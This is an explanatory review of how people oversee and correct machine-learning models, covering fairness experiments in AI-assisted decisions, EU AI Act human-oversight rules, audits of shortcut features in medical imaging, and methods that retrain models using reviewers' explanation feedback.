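The payment rules make the result harder to interpret. Reviewers earned more if the people they chose did well, but nothing extra for being fair. The researchers measured accuracy of about 91% to 92% for the generic models and 84.5% for the fair ones, though they didn't use a separate test set. Most reviewers would have earned more by always following either model. Those who followed the generic model may have noticed the discrimination and accepted it to earn more. Gender may also have been a real predictor of scores in this group of applicants. If so, the objection to using it is that it is harmful, not that it predicts badly.

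The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants, who said that at work they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted better guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on how their decisions turned out. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Joint Research Centre, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Kaya and Bogers (2026) write that studies comparing the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted hiring decisions are still scarce.

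### Explanations that highlight gendered words

An explanation can make people suspicious of an AI's predictions without helping them find its mistakes. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 online workers to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer every time, and participants earned a small bonus for each correct decision.

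The researchers trained two simple classifiers that shared no words. One used words related to the task, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words that predict gender, including obvious ones such as "husband" and "wife" and others, such as "dance" and "engineering", that are only correlated with gender. The researchers chose biographies on which both classifiers gave the same answer, so all participants received the same recommendations. One group saw the task-related words highlighted, another saw the gendered words highlighted, and a third saw no highlighting.

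The AI was right about 8 of the 14 people. All six of its errors fitted a stereotype, since it labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. The researchers measured fairness by comparing how often participants made the same kind of error about women and men. For professors, the gap is

**| share of female professors labelled "teacher" − share of male professors labelled "teacher" |**

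| | No highlighting | Task-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Average rating of the AI's fairness (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gap in errors about professors | 19.3 points | Larger than 19.3 | 9.7 points |

People noticed the gendered words and responded to them. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas article, Gallaga reports that people who saw these words were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI than people who saw task-related words. Among all participants who rated the AI's fairness, those who gave it the lowest rating overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who gave it the highest overrode 31%.

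The gap in errors halved, but accuracy did not improve. Participants who saw gendered words became more willing to call a woman a professor, whether or not she was one, and called more male professors teachers. The decisions became fairer by this measure because errors moved from one group to another, as in the invented example above. Accepting every recommendation would have given an accuracy of 57%, and all three groups of participants did about as well.

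The results for task-related words are more worrying for a reviewer who checks a model's reasons. Those words were a legitimate basis for telling professors from teachers, and the classifier was simple enough for the researchers to be confident that the explanations were faithful. Participants found the AI fairer and overrode it less, but the gap in errors grew. Approving a model's reasons is therefore not a check of its fairness, because a model that relies only on suitable features can still make most of its mistakes on one group.

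The size of these gaps depends on which biographies the researchers chose. They left out errors that went against the stereotype because they expected such errors to be less common in practice. If the AI had been more accurate, overriding its advice at random would also have reduced accuracy more.

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) distinguishes direct bias, where a model uses a protected characteristic, from indirect bias, where it uses something correlated with that characteristic. Explanations helped people recognise direct bias but not indirect bias, and made them more likely to agree with biased models. Telling people about the bias helped. This is consistent with the difficulty clinicians had with bone density, where they could recognise the age bias only if they connected bone density with age.

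### What EU law expects of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act depends on this kind of review. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate for the system, the people who oversee it must be able to:

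- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it is behaving unexpectedly
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of any available tools
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system safely.

High-risk systems include those used in employment and, according to the trade association Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), those that assess a person's creditworthiness. The obligations for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was in force by late July, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Article 14 will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring and lending, from 2 December 2027.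 The European Parliament gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI used as a safety component in products with their own EU safety rules. This group probably includes AI in medical devices.

The experiments suggest that some of these abilities are easier to provide than others. An employer can tell clinicians that models may be biased, which two thirds of those in the diagnosis study did not know. Helping them interpret the output is harder, since the heatmaps were meant to do that and did not reliably work.

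The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had a warning about discrimination, a breakdown of every grade and complete freedom to override, but their decisions were still discriminatory. Article 14 gives overseers the power to reject advice but no guidance on which advice to reject, and the professionals asked for that guidance. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend regularly monitoring AI-assisted decisions for bias. For example, an employer could compare how often equally qualified men and women get the job, which would reveal bias that can't be seen in any single decision.

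### Expert audits of medical models

Experts have been more successful when they examined the model itself and had time to test their suspicions. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee audited models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Researchers had recently reported high accuracy for such models, but many had taken their images of infected and uninfected patients from different sources, so any consistent difference between the sources would predict the label perfectly.

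DeGrave and colleagues trained models in the same way, using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and negative images from a single US hospital. The models lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from Spain. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the original ones also produced a large drop, even though the Spanish images all came from one region. Simpler models did no better. Counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 did not eliminate the drop either.

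To find the cause, DeGrave and colleagues used a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The resulting maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the patient's shoulders and the left and right side markers. They also trained a generative network to make X-rays of uninfected patients resemble those of infected patients, and the reverse. The network changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it frequently changed the side markers and image borders too.

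The researchers used these methods to identify suspect features, then tested those features by editing images. They swapped the side markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The negative image's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million, and the positive image's log odds fell by 5.63, dividing the odds by about 280. For comparison, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only about four raised the negative image's odds more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's odds more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image also raised the predicted odds substantially.

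Unlike the clinicians in the diagnosis study, the auditors were therefore able to compare hospitals, look for patterns across many images, and change one feature at a time to see what happened. They also had a reason to suspect the training data before they started.

Testing at another hospital would not have exposed every problem, because infected and uninfected patients were positioned differently in both collections. Models could also recognise a patient's sex in both collections, which would help them if infection rates differed between men and women. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the models' performance.

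Some of this work can be automated once experts know what to look for. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used classifiers that each respond to one spurious feature, such as the sharpness of an image. If such a classifier can predict which patients have COVID-19, that feature is present in the data. The method found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals.

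DeGrave and another group of colleagues later brought in dermatologists to examine models that distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless marks that resemble it. The method in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023) works as follows:

1. A generative model alters a photograph of the skin until the classifier changes its answer, while keeping the rest of the image as similar as possible.
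2. Dermatologists compare the versions and describe what has changed.
3. They judge whether each difference is medically meaningful.

The five classifiers in the audit relied partly on the pattern of pigment in the mark, which dermatologists also use. But they responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph as well.

Unlike a heatmap, a pair of images can show whether the colour, texture or brightness of the surrounding skin mattered. One of the researchers says in an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that revealing such problems would let developers correct them. However, the generative model may change several things at once, so a dermatologist's description of which feature mattered is still a hypothesis until someone changes that feature alone.

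These audits don't show that experts usually judge models correctly, because both examined models that turned out to have problems and neither measured how often the same experts would object to a sound model. The experts' advantage over clinicians at work may also come more from their methods and time than from greater expertise.

### When experts cannot see the feature

An expert can judge an altered image only if the change is visible and has a recognisable meaning. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) describes information that may meet neither condition. The researchers trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. The models' AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Radiologists widely believe that recognising race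 from such images is almost impossible.

The researchers looked for a visible feature that could explain the results:

| Possible explanation | What they tried | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predicting race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density | Predicting race from density and age | 0.61 |
| Illness | Predicting race from the diagnoses | At most 0.61 |
| A combination | Predicting race from age, sex, disease and body size | At most 0.65 |
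| Bone density | Removing the brightest parts of chest X-rays | Still about 0.95 for Black patients |

The researchers also checked whether the information about race was confined to one part of the X-ray. Removing any one of nine squares of the image made little difference, and in most cases a single square was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole X-ray. When they covered the areas that attribution maps highlighted, the AUC fell but remained at 0.67 or above. The models could still predict race after a filter had removed so much detail that no anatomy was recognisable, and they did better than chance on images reduced to 4 × 4 pixels.

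A reviewer could not point to such a feature on a heatmap, because it is spread across the image and has no name. Generating an altered image might not help either, since radiologists would have to recognise that the alteration changed the patient's apparent race.

Models do not predict race equally well from all medical images. Gichoya and colleagues mention an earlier study by Jabbour and others in which the AUC for race was only 0.66 on X-rays from 1,296 patients. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* used ultrasound videos of the heart. Its models predicted age and sex accurately but race less well, and their race predictions did not transfer well between institutions. Its experiments suggest that the models predicted race indirectly, through other characteristics that differed between racial groups. The same could be true of X-rays if the models use characteristics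 that Gichoya and colleagues did not test.

These models were also trained specifically to predict race. A model trained to detect disease might contain the same information without using it, so the results show only a risk of bias. Developers can look for biased predictions by comparing the model's error rates between groups of patients, using the race recorded in their files. Gichoya and colleagues cite a study by Seyyed-Kalantari and others that made this comparison for chest X-rays and found that models would wrongly classify more Black patients and more women as healthy. Such a comparison can reveal a harmful pattern even when no radiologist can see its cause, but it does not show whether the model uses race or something else that differs between the groups.

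## Using reviewers' corrections to retrain the model

When a model gives the right answer for the wrong reason, reviewers can't fix the problem by correcting the label. For example, a model might call an X-ray "diseased" because of the hospital tag. If the patient is diseased, the label is already right and ordinary training has nothing to correct, so the reviewer's objection has to enter training in some other form.

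In explanatory interactive learning, the model makes a prediction and shows an explanation for it, a person marks what is wrong with either, and the developer uses these corrections to retrain the model. To correct the model's reliance on a spurious feature, the person first has to notice that feature. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes detection as a prerequisite for many of the methods that stop a model from relying on such features.

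### Counterexamples with the same label

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, introduced explanatory interactive learning and a method for it called CAIPI, which works with any classifier:

1. Train the model on the labelled examples available so far.
2. Pick a new example that should be informative, such as one the model is unsure about.
3. Show the reviewer the example, the model's prediction and a LIME explanation.
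4. If the prediction is wrong, the reviewer supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the reviewer marks the parts of the input that the explanation wrongly treats as relevant.
5. For each marked part, make one or more copies of the example. Each copy keeps the label and changes only that part, for instance to a random value.
6. Add the example and its copies to the training data, and repeat until the reviewer's time runs out or the model is good enough.

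Suppose a reviewer marks the tag on all 1,000 radiographs in the invented hospital example, and CAIPI adds c copies of each image with the tag switched on or off at random. The tag matches the diagnosis in 95% of the original images but only half of the copies, so it matches in (0.95 + 0.5c)/(1 + c) of the whole training set. That is 72.5% with one copy per image and 57.5% with five. A sign in the bone that matches the diagnosis in 90% of the original images still matches in 90% of the whole set, because the copies do not change the bone.

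Teso and Kersting also allow replacing the marked part of each copy with the corresponding part of another example from the same class. That would fail for the tag, because 95% of the other diseased images have one too.

They tested the copies on 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. Each picture had a square in one corner. The square's shade depended on the picture's class in the training set but was random in the test set. Without corrections, a neural network got 48% of the test pictures right. One copy per training picture raised this to 82%, and three raised it to 85%. The corrections came from a program instead of a reviewer, and it marked the square perfectly in every training picture.

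Corrections also help only if the model can learn from them. In another test, Teso and Kersting used tiny coloured images in which two different rules always gave the same label, so a model could not learn from the labels which rule was right. Corrections from a simulated reviewer steered a linear classifier designed to use few features towards whichever rule the reviewer preferred. They had little effect on a similar classifier that spread its weight over many features.

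### A penalty on forbidden inputs

A developer who can calculate gradients doesn't need extra examples. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added the reviewer's marks to the loss that training minimises:

**L = − Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ ( Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²**

The symbols mean the following:

- xₙⱼ is part j of example n, such as one pixel.
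- yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to that class.
- Aₙⱼ is the reviewer's mask. It is 1 where the reviewer says that part j should not matter for example n, and 0 everywhere else.
- θᵢ is one of the model's parameters.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the second and third terms.

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and the third is a common way to keep parameters small. The second term, which is new, measures how much the model's log probabilities would change if a forbidden input changed slightly, and squares the result. For examples that no reviewer has marked, every Aₙⱼ is 0 and the term disappears. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients for forbidden inputs rather than enlarge them for permitted ones, because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient for a permitted input should be.

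A model with two inputs shows what the penalty does. Let the inputs be a lesion and a tag, each +1 if present and −1 if absent. Half of the patients are diseased. The lesion matches the diagnosis in 90% of the images and the tag matches it in 95%, independently of each other. A logistic model predicts disease with probability

**p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w_L · lesion + w_T · tag))**

where w_L and w_T are the weights. The reviewer forbids the tag in every image. The derivative of log p with respect to the tag is (1 − p)w_T, and that of log(1 − p) is −p·w_T, so the quantity inside the squared bracket is (1 − 2p)w_T. Minimising the loss with λ₂ = 0 gives these results:

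| λ₁ | Lesion weight | Tag weight | Accuracy at this hospital | Accuracy at a hospital with no tags | Spurious score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 2.94 | 95% | 50% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.66 | 1.93 | 95% | 50% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.55 | 0.84 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 1 | 2.06 | 0.12 | 90% | 90% | 0 |

Without the penalty, the tag has the larger weight and determines the prediction in every case. With a strong penalty, the lesion determines the prediction instead, which lowers accuracy by 5 points at this hospital and raises it by 40 at the other.

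The second row shows how an attribution map could mislead a reviewer. The penalised gradient has fallen by more than a third on average, so the tag would look fainter on the map. But the tag still outweighs the lesion, and the model makes exactly the same predictions as before. Part of the fall comes from lower confidence, since (1 − 2p) shrinks as p approaches 0.5. This is also why the lesion's weight dips before it recovers.

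The tag can affect the model's output even when the spurious score is 0. In the third row, adding a tag to an image with no lesion raises the predicted probability of disease from 8% to 33%. No prediction changes, but the higher probability would mislead a doctor who reads it. In the last row, the probability rises only from 10% to 13%.

Developers usually choose a setting such as λ₁ by trying several values on held-out data. In this example, the value that scored best on held-out images from the same hospital would be zero or too small to matter. Ross and colleagues therefore recommend increasing λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. In their tests, missing this target by a factor of ten did little harm, but a far larger λ₁ reduced the model's accuracy to chance.

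They tried the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner, whose shade indicated the digit in the training images but not in the test images. A network trained on the original digits scored 96% on test images. One trained on the digits with squares scored 55%, and adding the penalty restored the original accuracy. On the coloured images with two rules, they had to mark about 5% of the training examples to switch the network to the other rule. Marking only 50 examples, or 0.2%, was enough if every small batch of training data included some of them.

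The penalty can also help when nobody knows which inputs to forbid. Ross and colleagues trained one model, found the inputs where its gradients were largest, forbade those inputs, and trained another. Repeating this produces a series of models that are accurate for different reasons, and an expert can choose among them. On the digits, the second model already ignored the squares, but some later models used them again, so someone still has to judge which models to trust.

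### Diseased leaves and the jelly around them

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied a version of this penalty to a real scientific problem. They photographed discs cut from sugar beet leaves and laid on agar, a nutrient jelly. Some discs were healthy and others were infected with a fungus that causes leaf spots. A network trained on images with many more colour bands than an ordinary photograph told healthy from infected discs with 99% accuracy, which seemed too good for such a difficult task.

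The researchers explained the network's predictions with Grad-CAM, a feature attribution method that scores regions of an image using the network's last layer of visual features. They then clustered the resulting maps with a version of SpRAy. For infected leaves, the network relied on the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots. Measurements confirmed that agar under infected leaves reflected light differently from agar under healthy leaves.

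A plant physiologist examined the explanations and decided that the background was always a wrong reason. Because this judgement applied to all 2,410 images, a program could make the masks by marking everything outside the leaf. The researchers then retrained the network with a penalty on Grad-CAM scores in the background.

| Test images | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99% | 95% |
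| Background replaced with the average background colour | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average colour of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The last two rows matter most because they measure how the network performs when it can no longer use the agar as a clue, and they don't depend on Grad-CAM being faithful. The retrained network did better in both cases, and its maps now highlighted the leaf spots. But the artificial backgrounds were unlike anything in training, so some of the original network's errors may have come from the unfamiliar images rather than the loss of a useful clue.

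The same correction failed on ordinary colour photographs of the leaves. The researchers tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000 but could not make that network ignore the background completely. They suggest that it had less useful information to draw on besides the background, because the network that was corrected successfully relied mainly on light that ordinary photographs don't record.

Schramowski and colleagues also retrained a classifier to ignore the source tag that Lapuschkin's team had found on horse pictures. The new maps no longer highlighted the tag, and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from the tag. They did not report how removing the tag or adding it to other pictures affected the retrained classifier's predictions, which would have shown whether it still used the tag.

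### What the reviewer should mark

A reviewer can mark what the model should ignore or what it should attend to. *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on the clothing pictures. The study used one dataset with a square in a random corner of each picture and another in which the square's position depended on the class. The program that drew the squares, not reviewers, supplied the masks.

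| | No feedback | Mark the clothing | Mark the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random corners** | | | |
| Overlap of explanation and clothing (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy | 87.65% | 85.20% | 85.53% |
| **Corner depends on class** | | | |
| Overlap of explanation and clothing (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 88.00% | 84.50% | 86.21% |

Marking the square worked better on both measures. However, both kinds of feedback lowered accuracy, which Hagos and colleagues consider acceptable in exchange for better explanations. That conclusion is hard to accept from this experiment. The squares can't have done much harm to a network that scores nearly 88% without feedback, so there was little to repair, and the feedback made the explanations look better but the model slightly worse.

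A larger comparison supports the same choice of feedback. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) tested six correction methods, including HINT, which rewards a network for responding to the regions that people mark as important. On clothing pictures with squares, HINT scored 58.2%, no better than the uncorrected network's 58.3%, while the penalty of Ross and colleagues reached 89.4%. One plausible reason is that a model can pay more attention to the clothing without paying less to the square. Tuning may also have contributed, since HINT improved by 21 points when its masks were incomplete.

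People also tend to find it easier to recognise a wrong reason than to describe all the right ones. The plant physiologist could rule out the agar without knowing what an early infection looks like. Tao and Shokri (2025) argue the opposite in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, because an expert can point to the right region while labelling an image, but nobody can list every mistake a model might make. When the spurious feature is known, they would rather remove it from the data.

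Removal is a sensible first choice for a tag that developers can crop out of every image, including those the model will process in use. Blur and the patient's position are much harder to remove. Ross and colleagues also prefer a penalty to removal because reviewers' masks may be imprecise, and a penalty lets a model keep using a wrongly marked input if it is useful enough.

The marks don't have to be neat or numerous. Rao, Böhle and colleagues, in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, used rectangular boxes around objects, which cost much less than outlines. A box always includes some background, so a method that rewards attention everywhere inside it will reward some of the wrong things. Their preferred loss only increases the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box:

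**share = positive attribution inside the box / positive attribution in the whole image**

On a standard collection of photographs, drawing boxes on 1% of the training images (25 pictures) raised this share by up to 23 percentage points, while the F1 score for classification fell by 0.3 points. Boxes on 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes on all of them, and making the boxes 50% larger had almost no effect.

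Reviewers make other mistakes besides drawing loose boxes. Friedrich and colleagues found that most methods worked well with masks that covered only part of the square, but counterexamples worked much worse because each copy still contained the rest of the square. Real feedback may contain more troublesome errors. In experiments by Pesenti's team, for example, people moved correct face boxes to worse positions. The methods also differ in how much feedback they need. The penalty of Ross and colleagues needed marks on only a few dozen pictures, while counterexamples needed considerably more.

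### Training on the right region

Tao and Shokri also criticise the idea of adding a penalty to the loss. Training follows the gradient of the whole loss, and the gradients for right answers and right reasons can point in opposite directions and partly cancel. They therefore alternate between two steps:

1. Train the whole network on the labels as usual.
2. Hide everything outside the region that the expert marked, and record the features that the network's early layers extract from what is left. Then adjust one extra layer so that the features of the full image resemble those of the marked region.

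The second step changes only the extra layer, so it doesn't undo what the early layers have learned from the labels. It also needs no feature attribution, so it doesn't depend on attributions being faithful.

The test of the result is as useful as the method. Networks were trained on simple drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round ones, then tested on plain triangles and circles. A network that had learned the intended rule should do well on both the drawings and the plain shapes.

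| Training drawings | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58.7% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
| 100 | 62.3% | 60.6% | 81.3% |
| 500 | 76.4% | 79.5% | 89.0% |
| 1,000 | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |

The advantage shrinks as the training set grows, so expert marks seem most valuable when data are scarce. The method also did best on clean test images after training on images with planted squares. The experiments used small networks and mostly very simple drawings. Tao and Shokri acknowledge that their method can't force a model to use only the right reasons.

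They also argue that marks can be cheaper than more labels, citing prices of 1.2 cents to label an image and 3.6 cents to draw a box. At those prices, an image with both costs four times as much as one with only a label. Their method reduced the number of images needed by a factor of three to ten, so it would save annotation money only when that factor is above four. For rare diseases, where new patients are hard to find, needing fewer images matters more than the price of a box.

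### Would random marks have worked as well?

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested whether improvements in accuracy after retraining come from the reviewer's knowledge. It studied visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. These models often guess from the question alone. If most yes/no questions in the training data have the answer "no", a model can do well by answering "no" without using the picture.

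The researchers used a dataset whose common answers differ between training and test, so this kind of guessing fails. They retrained a standard model with HINT and with a related method, SCR, both of which make answers depend more on regions that people consider relevant. Then they repeated the training with the wrong regions. Before retraining, the model scored 40.1% on the test.

| Regions emphasised in training | HINT | SCR |
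|---|---|---|
| Relevant, according to people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changing on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

People's knowledge contributed almost nothing to the gain in accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra training simply disrupted what the model had learned about common answers. A cruder disruption reached 48.9% accuracy with 1% of the data and no human marks, by pushing the model towards giving every possible answer a score of zero. With HINT and relevant regions, the model's accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to 73.9%.

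The results by question type fit this account. HINT with relevant regions raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 41.1% to 65.2%, because "no" was the more common answer in training and "yes" was more common in the test. On questions about numbers, which require finding and counting objects, accuracy rose only from 12.0% to 13.8%. On a second dataset, where the common answers were the same in training and test, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

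Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) accepted this criticism and designed a method, VISFIS, to pass the same test. VISFIS adds four aims to ordinary training. The model should answer correctly from the important regions alone, be uncertain when given only unimportant regions, give unimportant regions no attribution, and have explanations that match people's marks. The table shows accuracy on test questions whose common answers differed from those in training.

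| Dataset | No feedback | VISFIS, human or exact marks | VISFIS, random marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated scenes | 36.8% | 43.8% | 33.3% |
| Photographs with labelled objects | 31.8% | 34.9% | 29.9% |
| Photographs with marks from people | 28.8% | 31.2% | 27.5% |

The model did worse with random marks than with no feedback, so the content of the marks must have mattered. The size of the benefit depends on the comparison. On the computer-generated scenes, the model reached 39.1% when trained without marks on images with random regions hidden, so the marks added about 4.7 points. The gain was largest in these scenes, where a program could identify exactly which objects mattered. HINT and SCR generally did no better here than training without marks, which supports Shrestha and colleagues' verdict on those two methods.

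*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) offers another reason for the earlier failures. These models receive a list of detected objects instead of the picture itself, and the detector often misses or misdescribes the object the question is about. Training a model to attend to a region can't help if its description of that region is wrong. Reich and Schultz found that such methods can be much more effective when the evaluation corrects for these detection errors.

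Rao and colleagues provide a different kind of control. In their training photographs, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so the labels could not show whether the task was to recognise the bird or the background. They gave one set of networks boxes around birds in 1% of the images. They gave another set the reverse feedback, which favoured everything outside the boxes. The test included waterbirds on land:

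| Feedback | Waterbirds on land classified as waterbirds |
|---|---|
| None | 43.4% |
| Attend to the bird | 56.1% |
| Attend to the background | 37.2% |

The last figure follows from their report that 62.8% of these pictures received the label "land". Opposite marks moved the predictions in opposite directions, which a general disruption of training would not do. The improvement is still modest. The uncorrected network did worst on this group, and after correction its accuracy on the group was only 6 points above chance.

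### When only the explanation improves

Penalising a model's explanations trains it to produce explanations that look better. Usually the easiest way for the model to do that is to rely less on the forbidden feature, but its explanations can also improve while it relies on the feature as much as before.

A gradient can be 0 even though the model relies on the tag, as in the earlier example of a tag's brightness. Suppose the output jumps from "healthy" to "diseased" at medium brightness and doesn't change at any other point, and the tag in every training image is either absent or fully bright. Ross and colleagues' penalty is then 0 on every image, yet adding a tag changes the prediction every time, and the spurious score is 1.

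Friedrich and colleagues checked each corrected network for such gaps with several attribution methods, including some not used in its training. Their experiments included clothing pictures with squares. For comparison, a network trained and tested on pictures without squares scored 89.1%.

| Correction | Test accuracy | Attribution on the square: gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
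| None | 58.3% | 25.0 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| Penalty on gradients | 89.4% | 0.0 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 78.6% | 2.1 | 4.6 | 38.1 |
| Counterexamples | 87.7% | 8.1 | 24.4 | 31.1 |

The network trained with a penalty on gradients looks perfect when the reviewer inspects gradients, but clearly imperfect with the other two methods. Its accuracy suggests that the gradients were closer to the truth in this case. The network trained with a penalty on Grad-CAM had by far the cleanest Grad-CAM maps, but it was the least accurate of the three corrected networks, 9 points below the one trained on counterexamples. It had also learned the training pictures less well, so the square may not explain the whole shortfall.

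On photographs of skin lesions, some of which contained coloured patches, the same penalty cut the Grad-CAM score on the patches from 35.2 to 0.9, while accuracy stayed at 88.4%. The lower score is weak evidence that the correction was useful, because the score measures what training had minimised. Friedrich and colleagues take it as proof, but since the patches occurred naturally, the researchers had no matching set of images without patches to show whether the network still relied on them.

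Ying and colleagues give a more general reason for caution. With the most faithful explanations, a model was right about 90% of the time when its explanation closely matched people's marks, and about 12.5% of the time when it matched them least. With unfaithful explanations, the match had essentially no relationship to whether the model answered a given question correctly.

They also tested whether several measures of "right reasons", such as whether a model ignores changes to unimportant regions, could predict its accuracy when the common answers changed. Ordinary accuracy on familiar data correlated with accuracy on the changed data at 0.863. Adding the new measures lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.852.

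The more direct test is to compare the spurious score and the predicted probabilities before and after retraining. The edited images should be new, since a model trained on counterexamples may have learned what the earlier ones look like. Retraining a second model with random masks would show how much of any improvement came from the reviewer. One of the six methods Friedrich and colleagues compared did badly on a similar control. It improved accuracy on handwritten digits with squares by 18.2 points with correct masks and 17.8 points with arbitrary ones.

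A model that passes this test for one feature may still fail it for others. After Friedrich and colleagues penalised the model for relying on the coloured patches in the skin photographs, the maps highlighted the dark corners of the images, another possible spurious feature that they had not known about. The discovery was useful, but it meant that the reviewer had to judge the model again.

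## Judging the features inside a model

A reviewer who marks the hospital tag on one X-ray after another makes the same judgement many times. Alternatively, a developer can find the internal features a model relies on in general and ask a person about each one once. An internal feature here is a quantity the model computes that rises when something such as a tag or a patch of water is present. TCAV also tests a network's internals, but only for concepts the developer has named. The methods below find features the network has learned, and the reviewer then names them.

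### Asking crowd workers about image features

The last step of a typical image classifier computes each class's score as a weighted sum of internal features. A feature's contribution to a class is its average value on images of that class multiplied by its weight for that class. If a feature that responds to water averages 2 on photographs of otters and has a weight of 0.5 for the "otter" class, it adds an average of 1 to the "otter" score for those photographs.

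Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, used this to study a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They took the five features that contributed most to each class. Earlier work had labelled these features for 232 classes, which left 768 classes and 3,840 pairs of a class and a feature. For each pair, crowd workers saw:

- the five photographs of the class that activated the feature most
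- a heatmap of each photograph, showing where the feature was responding
- an altered copy of each photograph that exaggerated whatever the feature responds to.

The workers said whether the feature focused on the main object, the background or a separate object. Five people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The 137 workers labelled 468 of the 3,840 pairs (12%) as spurious. With the earlier labels, the total is 630 of 5,000.

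Some votes were close. For one feature of the Alpine ibex, a wild goat, three workers said it focused on the mountain behind the animal and two said it focused on the ibex. Nobody knows the right answers for all these pairs, so the study can't measure the workers' hit rate or false-alarm rate.

The workers also judged only whether a feature was part of the object, which is a narrower question than whether it is legitimate. This question works well for a hospital tag, but it would not catch a model that predicts pneumonia from low bone density, because the bones are part of the patient.

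### Ranking images by their spurious features

Once people have labelled the features, a program can sort every image in a class by how strongly it shows the spurious ones. Wang and colleagues define the spuriosity of image x for class c as

**(1/n) · Σᵢ ( rᵢ(x) − μᵢ ) / σᵢ**

The sum covers the n features people labelled spurious for that class. Feature i has the value rᵢ(x) on the image, and its mean and standard deviation across the class are μᵢ and σᵢ. Suppose water is the only spurious feature for otters, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A photograph with a value of 3 scores 2, and one with a value of 1 scores −2, so the ranking runs from otters in water down to otters on land.

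The researchers compared 89 models' accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked test images in each of the 357 classes with a spurious feature. All the models did worse on the low-ranked images, by about 10 to 30 percentage points. The same classes tended to have large gaps in different models (an average correlation of 0.69), so labels collected with one model are useful for others trained on the same data.

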